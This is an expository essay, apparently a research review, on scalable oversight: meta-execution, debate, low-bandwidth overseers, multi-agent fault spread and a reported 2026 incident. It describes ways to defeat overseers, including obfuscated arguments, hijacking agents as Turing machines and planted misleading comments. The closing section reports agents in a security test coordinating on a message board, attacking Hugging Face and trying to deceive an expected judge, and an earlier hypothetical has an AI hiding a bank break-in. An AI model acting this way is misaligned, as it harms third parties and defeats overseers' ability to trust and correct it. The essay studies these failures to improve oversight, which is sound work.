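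A bad argument could pass this review in two ways. First, a single step might be wrong but look right because something inside it is misleading. Christiano thinks a further round of amplification can deal with that by examining the step in smaller pieces. Second, the agent might be wrong to find the list of steps convincing. An attacker could exploit the second failure with an argument that convinces the agent, and still convinces it when it reviews its evaluation, then reviews that review, and so on without end.

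Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, it limits security, because no number of rounds can make attacks harder to find than the fixed point is. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived every review should be called unreasonable. His difficulty finding an example is only weak reassurance, since the worry is about adversaries who can think of arguments that he can't. He considered it much more likely that meta-execution would be unable to evaluate arguments at all, so agents would have to read them directly.

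### False conclusions with no flaw that anyone can find

Later research on debate found a problem with the case that Christiano had thought easier, in which a single step is wrong. In debate, another proposal for supervising capable AI systems, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each can challenge a step in the other's argument, and the other must then divide that step into smaller ones. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments that defeat this process. Such an argument has a false conclusion, so at least one of its steps must be false, but neither debater knows which.

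For example, a 617-digit number might be the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor in the first hundredth of the possible range, none in the second hundredth, and so on. Exactly one of these hundred statements is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1% chance of picking the false statement to challenge. If the dishonest debater then divides that statement into a hundred more, the honest debater again has a 1% chance. Checking every candidate factor would mean trying about 10³⁰⁸ numbers.

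Examining the steps in smaller pieces, as Christiano suggested in 2016, doesn't help here, because each smaller step looks as sound as the larger one did. If each of a hundred steps is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so a judge could refuse to believe any argument with so many uncertain steps. But the judge would then also have to reject some true conclusions that depend on long chains of steps nobody can check completely.

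*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial remedy. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, so it doesn't need to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator can insist that the number has a factor while giving each of the hundred ranges only a 1% chance of containing it. The prover can't exploit these estimates because it has no better idea of where the factor is.

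An honest prover must also be able to win when its claim is true, and for this the argument has to be stable: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the probability of the conclusion much. Let f(p₁, …, pₙ) be the probability of the conclusion when the smaller claims have probabilities p₁ to pₙ. In outline, the condition is that

|f(p₁, …, pₙ) − f(q₁, …, qₙ)| is small whenever every |pᵢ − qᵢ| is small.

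A chain of a hundred independent steps that must all hold fails this condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. By contrast, a conclusion that needs at least half of a hundred independent observations to be correct is almost certain whether each observation is 80% or 79% likely to be correct.

When a stable argument exists, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The guarantee doesn't cover true conclusions supported only by fragile arguments. It also doesn't apply directly to meta-execution, which has no second AI with an incentive to challenge the estimates. Meta-execution still has the original problem, though, because a hundred agents may each check one step and find it plausible, which may lead the agent above them to accept a false conclusion.

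### An intuition that nobody can break down

A task can't be divided forever. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to explain how they did it. If the intuition behind such an answer is unreliable, an attacker can create a situation where everything depends on it. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and give an irrational answer.

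The agents around that person can still limit the damage. They can ask the question in many random variations, so that the reaction to one wording doesn't determine the answer. They can compare the person's reactions with those to similar cases. They can also examine the question in the abstract for reasons to distrust intuition on it.

Finally, they can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. Suppose the agents initially give the claim "doing X is extraordinarily important" a 0.1% probability and judge the reaction to be ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reaction then raises the probability only to about 1%.

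An attacker would therefore need an intuition that fails in the same way across many variations and gives no sign of being unreliable. Such intuitions may exist. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal when recoloured or turned on their side. We can measure the lines with a ruler, but we have no similar instrument for many moral and philosophical questions. Christiano replies, much as he did about the fixed point, that if an intuition passes all these tests, it is unclear on what grounds we would call it a vulnerability. That is a fair answer if the goal is to reach the conclusions a person would endorse after careful reflection, but it doesn't show that those conclusions are true.

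Christiano thought people could test many of these claims right away by playing the agents themselves. They could compare the decisions they reach through pointers with those they reach directly. They could also choose a simple idea and check whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone designs the inputs to expose them to it. He had already tried meta-execution in a programming project called Dwimmer, which left him more optimistic about these claims but unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming. He expected it would be hard to tell whether meta-execution improved security, even if it worked.

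### Harmless steps that run an attacker's program

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed. He gave $3,000 of it to Eric Langlois, a commenter who argued that an attacker could take over the whole system without corrupting any single agent.

Langlois's argument uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. A head moves along a tape and reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules determines which symbol it writes and which direction it moves next. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can imitate any Turing machine and therefore run any program.

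Agents in meta-execution could quite easily run a program described in their input, such as a Turing machine. One pointer can refer to the tape's contents and another to the head's position. One agent reads the current symbol, a second looks up the rule for it, and a third returns a new tape with that symbol changed. Each agent sees very little and answers its question correctly, but if an attacker wrote the program, the attacker chooses what the system produces.

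Langlois suspected that any system able to answer general questions would treat some inputs as programs, though a particular set of agents might refuse to. His reason was that ordinary software is so often Turing-complete by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of examples by the writer Gwern Branwen, explains that attackers can use such accidental computers against the rest of the system. One of Langlois's own examples is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker with no control over a program's code can often still make it carry out a new program, using limited influence over the order in which fragments of the code run. Langlois added that limiting resources does not solve the problem.

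William Saunders, an alignment researcher, suggested that designers might have to accept that the system can run arbitrary programs, and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. It would then help if the system could detect such inputs, but agents that see only small pieces are badly placed to do so. Smaller inputs could therefore make the system less safe even while making each agent safer. For example, someone who reads a whole letter may recognise a fraud from the way the flattery, the deadline and the request for money fit together, while agents who each read one sentence may find nothing wrong.

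Christiano described Langlois's argument as an intuition pump, an informal way to make a conclusion feel plausible, and it leaves room for a reply. Running a program is not harmful in itself, since the system can report the result without acting on it, and anyone who asks what a program prints wants the system to run it. The danger comes when the system obeys instructions in material it was only supposed to read. Dividing the material doesn't prevent this, because the agents may put the instructions back together as they work. The system would also need to track where each piece came from, as some later systems for language-model agents do.

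### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. He did not explain why in the note. In the prize thread, he said an earlier comment had ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification and forced him to lower his goals, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. His other writing suggests two reasons why small inputs would not be enough.

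A group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines an agent that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the group is now pursuing a fixed description of the user's values and may no longer try to leave the user able to correct it. Good sense alone would not prevent this. The human overseer would have to understand which kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible, and Christiano expected that to require theoretical progress.

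Christiano also describes how trouble could start without any such question. Agents pass ideas and habits on to one another, and some spread better than others. This selection could eventually favour patterns that pursue their own goals. He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, but he found the subject confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

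The other reason, which seems closer to what he meant in the note, is that some human abilities can't be divided into smaller tasks. Dai's example is an expert translator, who may be unable to explain how she arrives at a good translation and can only produce one by reading the sentence. Showing her the whole sentence exposes her to any attack it contains, but showing her only single words loses most of her skill. In the prize thread, Christiano's first obstacle that might make his approach fail was that important parts of human thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely. He responded by dividing such tasks anyway and accepting that the system would do some of them worse than the person it learned from.

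## The overseer who reads only short questions

A translator who sees only one word at a time loses most of her skill but becomes harder to attack. Christiano accepts this trade in *Universality and security amplification*. He argues that if a group can divide every task into simple enough questions, none will contain an attack, and tries to work out how simple the questions would have to be.

In his argument, a query is anything a person could ask an agent in a text conversation. Suppose the complexity of queries can be measured, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent. The group answers a complex query by splitting it into simpler ones. If every agent behaves well on what it reads, so does the group, so an attack on the group must lead some agent to read a query of complexity k_A or more. The original query is more complex than any of its pieces, so its complexity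 must be greater than k_A. The group is therefore harder to attack than one agent, and a group made up of such groups is harder still.

Splitting has to stop somewhere. Let k₀ be the complexity below which queries are too simple to divide any further. Christiano then needs five things:

1. a procedure for breaking queries down;
2. a definition of complexity;
3. an argument that every query above k₀ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
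4. an argument that every query below k₀ is safe;
5. an argument that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible.

Meta-execution is his candidate for the procedure, since its agents can work on a query through pointers without reading all of it.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

To define complexity, Christiano imagines being asked to make up a query at random. He chooses at random among all the strategies he can think of that are not actively malicious, such as typing random characters, asking about something that happened in his own life, or sorting all possible questions into a hierarchy and tossing a coin at each branch. But half of the time, he makes up a query by this same procedure, imagines answering it, and picks one of the subqueries that come up along the way. The procedure refers to itself, but each pass has an even chance of ending, so it soon stops.

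Let µ(Q) be the probability that the procedure produces the query Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, so a query that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of tries. Christiano proposed in 2016 that each round of security amplification should multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. A round that adds one bit to the complexity of the simplest attack doubles the difficulty of finding it by random search.

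An attacker may not care which wording he sends, so Christiano also defines the complexity of a distribution of queries, η, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any query Q. Suppose an attack has 1,024 possible wordings, each with a complexity of 40 bits, and the attacker picks one at random. Then η(Q) is 2⁻¹⁰ and µ(Q) is 2⁻⁴⁰ for each wording, so the distribution has a complexity of 30 bits. This is the right figure if any of the wordings would serve the attacker, because someone drawing queries at random from µ would need about 2³⁰ draws to hit one of them, and about 2⁴⁰ to hit a particular one.

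### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

Christiano includes the self-referring strategy because it makes subqueries common. Suppose every query splits into N subqueries, and Q′ is a subquery of several parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The procedure can produce Q′ by choosing that strategy (probability ½), making up one of the parents (probability µ(Qᵢ)) and then picking Q′ from the parent's N subqueries (probability 1/N). Adding this up over all the parents gives

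µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

If there are m equally likely parents, each with a complexity of k bits, the sum in brackets is m × 2⁻ᵏ. Taking logarithms,

k(Q′) ≤ k + log₂(2N) − log₂ m.

When N is 16, log₂(2N) is 5. For parents of 40 bits, the bound works out as follows.

| Number of possible parents | Subquery has at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits |
| 16 | 41 bits |
| 32 | 40 bits |
| 64 | 39 bits |
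| 1,024 | 35 bits |

With 64 possible parents, the subquery is at least one bit simpler than its parent. With 16, the bound is 41 bits, which is above the parent's own 40, so the subquery may still be simpler but this argument doesn't prove it. The dividing line is at 32 parents, or 2N. For the argument to prove that the subquery is simpler, someone who sees only the subquery must have less than one chance in 32 of guessing which parent it came from, so the split must discard more than five bits of information about the parent.

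Pointers make this easier. The subquery "when did [a] happen?" could come from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or many other questions about the timing of events, so an agent that reads it learns almost nothing about the original question.

The bound is weakest where an attacker would want it to be. Suppose he writes a strange sentence that some agent has to read whole to judge its truth. Very few other queries would lead to a subquery containing that sentence, so the first row of the table applies and the bound gives no reduction. To get one, the agents would have to break up the sentence as well.

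Christiano gives two reasons to expect better results than the formula predicts. A very simple subquery might come up directly through one of the other strategies, whatever its parents are. The effective number of parents also grows if the group faces a range of possible queries instead of one fixed query.

He writes that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use," though he expects that someone can find a better one. He thinks a better definition will depend on dividing tasks so that the links from subquestions back to questions form a small-set expander, a network in which any small group of points has links to many points outside the group. A small set of subquestions could then have come from a much larger set of questions, so nobody could work backwards from the subquestions to the questions. He left that analysis to anyone interested.

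µ also describes what a well-meaning person would come up with, and an attacker may think of quite different things. A query that is a one-in-a-trillion accident for Christiano could be the first idea of someone who knows how people go wrong. By his definition the attack is still complex, because it takes a lot of selection to get from his random queries to that one, but an attacker with the right knowledge has already done the selecting.

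### A hundred million queries

The fourth step requires k₀ to be lower than k_A, so Christiano estimates how complex the simplest attack on a person might be. He imagines this person as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has heard about every danger anyone can think of.

One person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. A person can also come up with many queries at once, and the team only has to test the ones that look like possible attacks. Christiano also suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people drawing queries at random. He concludes that it seems easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He would be surprised if they did, and he thinks the team could probably train the overseer to resist any attack it found.

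He feels "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure at what intermediate size attacks would begin to appear. These judgments are one researcher's intuitions, and no one has tested them.

William Saunders worked out roughly how much an agent could read at each size.

| What the agent reads | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
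|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of ordinary English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

Ordinary English allows more words because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. Even so, the size Christiano trusts is about one short sentence, and he distrusts a size that is still shorter than many newspaper sentences.

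Saunders calls an agent under this restriction a low-bandwidth overseer. The questions it reads and the answers it gets back must all come from a small, finite set, but it can pass on anything else through pointers. He contrasts it with a high-bandwidth overseer, a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the task as possible. Many descriptions of Christiano's plan, including Cotra's personal assistant, suggest a high-bandwidth overseer. Saunders had pictured one too, and he became more nervous about the plan when he realised that its security depends on a low-bandwidth overseer.

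### Replacing the person with a table

If a human overseer can receive only a finite number of different inputs, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in a table beforehand. The system could then look up answers in the table instead of asking the overseer. If the overseer's responses to the same input vary, the table can hold several of them.

At 30 seconds each, filling in 10⁸ entries would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, or a staff of 400 about one year. Filling in 10³⁰ entries would take eight billion people, working without a break, more than eight thousand times the age of the universe.

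Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that any number of copies of a lookup table could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. It is much easier to imagine a group of sensible people working through a hard problem together than a table of replies to ten-word questions doing so, even though the table contains everything those people would contribute.

### What a clean test would prove

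Suppose a team draws 10⁸ queries at random from µ, shows them all to the overseer and finds no attack. If a fraction p of random queries were attacks, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ,

where n is the number of queries. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 random queries in 10⁸ are attacks. No single attack can be more common than all of them together, so the simplest attack has a complexity of at least 25 bits.

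But this limits only how often attacks turn up when nobody is looking for them. Suppose there is one attack, and its probability under µ is one in a billion. The test would miss it about 90% of the time. A program that drew a million random queries a second from µ and tried each one on a copy of the overseer would find it after about 17 minutes on average. A search that learned from near misses could be much faster, and training is a search of this kind.

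*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts something similar when AI agents do alignment research and people review it. Optimisation pressure removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of those that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch. The error rate in a random sample of ordinary research would be a poor guide to what gets past review.

Checking every entry in a complete table would give much stronger protection than sampling. If the table contains no attacks, no search within it can find one, however clever. Random draws aren't a complete check, because a query with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is harmless, and the overseer must never read anything outside the table.

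The table can be this small only if people can divide useful work into questions this short.

### Knowledge that people can't take apart

Christiano describes an impoverished overseer that would know less than the person it came from and could answer only the billion most common queries. After enough rounds of amplification, an overseer that once spoke French might only be able to suggest looking up the words in a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable as long as the overseer remains universal, meaning that a large enough group of copies can still become arbitrarily capable. The questions simpler than k₀ would then form a small core of reasoning that could produce behavior of any sophistication if used enough times.

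In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai asks what happens if the lost knowledge includes how to be corrigible. A person helping someone first forms a picture of them, from what he can see and a lifetime's experience of people, and uses it to work out what a request means. He then looks for an action that satisfies the request, respects the other person's values and leaves them in control, balancing these aims when they conflict. Most people could not explain how they do this, and the skill may be no easier to divide than the translator's.

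The plan relies on this knowledge whenever an overseer divides a task, because dividing a request well requires understanding what the person wants. An overseer who sees the whole request can use this knowledge but is exposed to any attack the request contains. If the system also breaks up the work of dividing the request, no agent can use that knowledge.

Language causes similar trouble because many sentences have more than one meaning, and it often takes a good knowledge of the language to notice. An overseer without that knowledge would take requests too literally and wouldn't know when it had misunderstood. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money for him. The AI breaks into his bank and hides the evidence, because it never learned that he would think this wrong.

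A group that lacks this knowledge could try to get it from outside, by reading books, watching films or asking people. Dai sees two difficulties. First, if the agents contribute only the ability to follow instructions literally, it isn't clear why anyone should use them instead of training a model directly on the same material. Second, the original dilemma returns, because large questions may contain something that corrupts the outside expert the group is learning from, while small ones won't get the group all the knowledge it needs. Dai concludes that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he doesn't see how.

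The objection is that small inputs can make a system harder to correct as well as less skilful. If a system translates badly, its users can see the problem and hire a translator. But a system that is poor at noticing when it has misunderstood its users lacks part of what was supposed to let them correct it.

### Rebuilding the skill from small questions

In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and misunderstandings. He hoped for a core that would get better at this as the group grew and would not start to work against the user along the way.

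He was fairly optimistic that groups could rebuild a lost skill. To translate French into English, they might first turn the text into a description of its meaning, then turn that description into English. One agent might ask whether a phrase is an idiom, another search a database for sentences with the same construction, and a third ask whether a proposed meaning fits those sentences.

Dai asked Christiano to try this on a sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It can mean that a few of the undisciplined children were restless, or that undisciplined children in the class tended to be restless. In Christiano's sketch, an agent splits the sentence in two at every possible place and asks for the most plausible meanings of each half. For each pair of meanings, it asks what they would mean together and how likely anyone would be to say that. This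 produced the first reading. Christiano said that finding the second reading would take a much deeper tree, and perhaps a search through a very large collection of sentences.

Christiano had also tried a game with pictures, based on a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving. Two players argue in front of a judge about what a picture shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that an ear is pointed because two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to the shade of a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a group could work upwards from single pixels and recognise the cat. Three informal rounds can't establish much, but the game shows how a skill that feels instantaneous might be described in small steps.

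Dai suspected that the people in such a group would act as "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that somebody could simply program. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification could train a fast model to imitate it. A person who reads ten words can also respond in many more ways than a hand-written rule can. He estimated that if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance it will use an explicit core that people understand and a 50% chance it will use a messy one learned from people.

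This led Dai to object that the subtasks might be harder to learn than the task itself. A model can learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but to translate in Christiano's way, it would first have to learn linguistics. Similarly, a model might learn from measurements to predict some property of a molecule, while a group that breaks the problem down might have to simulate quantum mechanics. Current language models can both translate and discuss grammar, so the first example is less convincing now, but the general point still holds. Christiano accepted it as a constraint. The tree of questions can be absurdly large, because the trained model never has to work through all of it, but learning the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task. Where a model relies on a pattern that works but that nobody can explain, he thought the group should use the same pattern, and that someone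 would have to argue separately that it was safe.

### Experts outside the system

Christiano conceded that every use of an outside expert trades benefit against risk, and he claimed only to have moved the problem. A vulnerable person who supplies the judgments in training can spread a fault into every later model. If she is a consultant instead, the group can decide what to ask her, compare her answers with other evidence, and store what it learns as information without adopting it as a way of thinking.

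This answers part of Dai's dilemma. The group can risk asking a consultant large questions that it could not safely ask its own members, because she has no authority over it. But the group still has to judge whether her answer is sound, and it may not know enough to do that when the question is about what the user really wants.

### Mistakes that are not betrayals

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about the word "corrigible". Dai had taken it to require a near-human ability to understand the user. Christiano said he meant an AI that helps as well as it can, whatever its abilities. He called Dai's reading reasonable, given what Christiano had published, and the objection "reasonable but not decisive". Dai later added a note to his post saying that the two used the word differently.

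By Christiano's definition, the AI that breaks into the bank because it doesn't know any better has made a mistake. It would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise stop it. He thinks incorrigible behavior is easier to prevent than mistakes, because it requires a deliberate act, such as deceiving the user. No AI or person can avoid every mistake, because that would require knowing everything that matters.

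The distinction preserves the claim that a low-bandwidth overseer could be corrigible, but it does not settle how much harm an honest, ignorant assistant might do. Dai argued that an AI that understood its user less well than a typical person does would have to refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that such an AI would be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is one of many factors in safety, and he expected catastrophic honest mistakes to be rare. Another participant expected such mistakes by default in any open-ended task.

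Saunders described the choice of how much the overseer sees as a scale. An overseer that sees a lot may be competent but end up working against the user, while one that sees very little may never turn against the user but be too incompetent to keep the user in control. He didn't know whether any point in between would be good enough on both counts. He pointed out that the limits apply only while the overseer is at work, so researchers could first spend years training people for the role, looking for questions that mislead them and writing a manual on how to divide tasks safely.

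### Steering around questions that people get wrong

A table of human answers contains the errors people reliably make, and asking again doesn't remove them. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a way to tolerate some of these errors. The institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* applies it to debate. In debate, as in amplification, a large tree of reasoning ends in small questions that people answer.

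Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. If the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

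Suppose ε is 1%, and 1,000 equally common questions cover everything people might have to answer. Bob can overrule the answers to ten of them. If Alice's case rests on five questions, he can overrule all five and win. If it rests on what most of the 1,000 answers indicate, and nearly all of them support her, he can't change the result. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim survives any errors people might make on 1% of questions. Irving was less sure what would happen with realistic debaters.

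Bob can't list every question where he would overrule the human answer, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob's state at the start and calling it Cliff. For each question, the system asks Cliff whether to overrule the human, then resets him. It also tests Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many answers. The drawback is that Cliff must work out a great deal in advance.

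The meaning of ε depends on which distribution of questions it refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters may steer towards questions that hardly anyone asks, and most of those could fall within the 1% that people get wrong. The error rate on ordinary questions would then be almost useless for predicting errors in the debate. Researchers could instead use the questions that trained debaters do ask, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people are usually right about them. Christiano's µ has a similar weakness. Half of its draws are subqueries, so it does cover questions that come up when people divide tasks, but those tasks are drawn at random, whereas an attacker would choose them deliberately.

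A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers. Irving suggested checking some questions with larger teams of experts who have more time. Otherwise, researchers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second method "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on what still allows useful work.

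The commenter also worried that the rule might be too strict. If Bob chooses his set after he has seen the claim, he can pick every question that bears on it. Questions about one family of proteins, for example, are a tiny fraction of what people are asked, so he could overrule every human answer on the subject. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without those answers. The method may protect best where knowledge is broad and overlapping, and may leave specialised claims unsettled.

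### From corrigible agents to a corrigible group

Christiano has no proof of his fifth step. His example of a group that asks what the user values and then which behavior is best according to those values confused both Dai and Saunders. Christiano explained that an agent should avoid the second question and instead ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values. The agent can then choose to learn more about the user first, and can notice that a step such as making sure nobody can interfere is bad.

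Even an agent that asks for the fastest way to make toast may get a plan that ignores everything but speed, so Christiano would have it ask for the advantages and disadvantages of each method at the same time. He thought agents could probably do all their planning this way, but he wasn't sure, and couldn't say exactly what rule they should follow.

A reader on LessWrong put the doubt more bluntly. Meta-execution sounded to him like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and he saw no reason why the bureaucracy would behave well. Others have replied that people in real bureaucracies often don't share their organisation's goals, whereas copies of a corrigible agent would. Designers would also have to work out good procedures only once, because every copy could use them, while a human organisation has to teach its procedures to each new employee. But honest people with the same aims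 still struggle to coordinate when each knows something the others don't, and low-bandwidth agents are always in that position.

Combining correct answers can also produce a wrong conclusion. The post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that existing methods for dividing up hard judgments, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten agents may each report a sign that a plan is safe when all ten relied on the same document. The agent above them can't tell from their short answers that this is only one piece of evidence.

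## Agents that read untrusted text: spreading faults and the CaMeL defence

Christiano's low-bandwidth agents send each other short answers and pointers. In most systems built from language models, each agent instead reads the full text of what the others write, along with any emails, web pages and files the task involves. Such systems are easier to build and let every agent use all of its skill, but one agent's fault can spread to the rest through ordinary text.

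### One faulty agent in a working group

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured the damage by planting one faulty agent in each of six existing systems. The systems had two to five agents, all running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and the other agents didn't know anything was wrong. In one version, a language model rewrote the chosen agent's instructions so that the agent kept its role but made mistakes that were hard to spot. In the other, a language model intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

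Two of the systems were linear, with each agent handing its work to the next. Two were flat, with agents communicating as equals. The other two were hierarchical, with one agent above others that could also communicate among themselves.

| Organisation | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% |
| Flat | 10.5% |
| Linear | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger falls for the hierarchical systems, of 12.1% and 9.2%. With only two systems of each kind, it is also hard to say what made the difference. In one hierarchical system, two agents debate and a third judges, so the judge always has another answer to compare with the faulty one. In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it had no second version to compare.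 The hierarchy may have helped mainly because one agent saw two attempts at the same work, which is close to Huang and colleagues' explanation.

A fault did more harm in an agent higher in the chain of command. In a two-agent programming system, the score was 29.3 out of 100 when the agent that wrote the code was faulty and 25.3 when the agent that gave the instructions was faulty. In a simulated software company with five agents, the score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

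When the share of wrong lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the errors were obvious enough that other agents noticed them and asked for corrections. Some systems even scored higher than they had without planted errors, because an agent fixing a planted mistake sometimes fixed an older one too. But reassuring comments made errors harder to catch. In one example, the agents caught a bug in a piece of code but let it through when a comment said it had been corrected. Huang and colleagues found that such comments, which are minor attacks in Christiano's sense, could mislead all six systems.

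The team tried telling every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector, an extra agent that read every message and corrected it before passing it on. A three-agent linear system solved 76.2% of programming problems without a faulty agent and 43.3% with one whose instructions had been rewritten. With both repairs, it solved 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss.

This is a strong result against mistakes, but the planted agents only wrote bad code and did not try to manipulate the inspector. An inspector that reads everything is also the agent most exposed to attack.

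### With and without a coordinator

In a larger experiment, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organising agents that nobody had tampered with. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same, changed only the model and the organisation, and tested 260 combinations.

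| Organisation | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Failures compared with one agent | Error factor from the run records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | none | 1 | 1 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Equals who debate | 47.7% | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with helpers | 46.3% | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with helpers also talking directly | 45.2% | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

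The paper's abstract and introduction stress the last column, in which a coordinator cuts the error factor from 17.2 to 4.4. This factor estimates, from the text of each run, the extra work that failures between agents cause. It does not mean that separate agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The column of failures, calculated here from the completion rates, shows a much smaller effect, and the paper puts the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. When the team controlled for other measures of coordination, the error factor by itself did not significantly predict how well a system performed.

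The separate agents also never read one another's work, so their poor result can't come from faults spreading and instead shows what happens when nobody compares the answers. A more useful comparison for judging the effect of free conversation is between agents that debate as equals and helpers that report to a coordinator. The two groups completed about the same number of tasks, but the coordinator's group less often left out facts it had already established (8.3% against 11.2%). Failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4% when the helpers could also talk to each other directly.

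Whether the task could be divided mattered more than any of this. A coordinator raised completion by 81% in financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another followed the news. But it halved completion in Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last. There, the agents used up their budget discussing a job that one of them could have done in three turns.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

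In both experiments, researchers decided which agents could communicate with each other. In July 2026, a far larger group of agents at OpenAI organised itself during a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test must break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

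The fullest account of how they behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names that model as the main driver and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

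Three hours after an agent with an impossible task first asked for ideas, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. METR noticed that agents often followed messages that seemed far too terse for an outsider to understand, perhaps because the writer and the reader were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. One agent began handing out work to hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

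A mistaken belief spread in the same way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic judge would check how each flag had been obtained. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a judge. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the judge they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face resulted mainly from their search for information about it.

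### Who joined, and who did not

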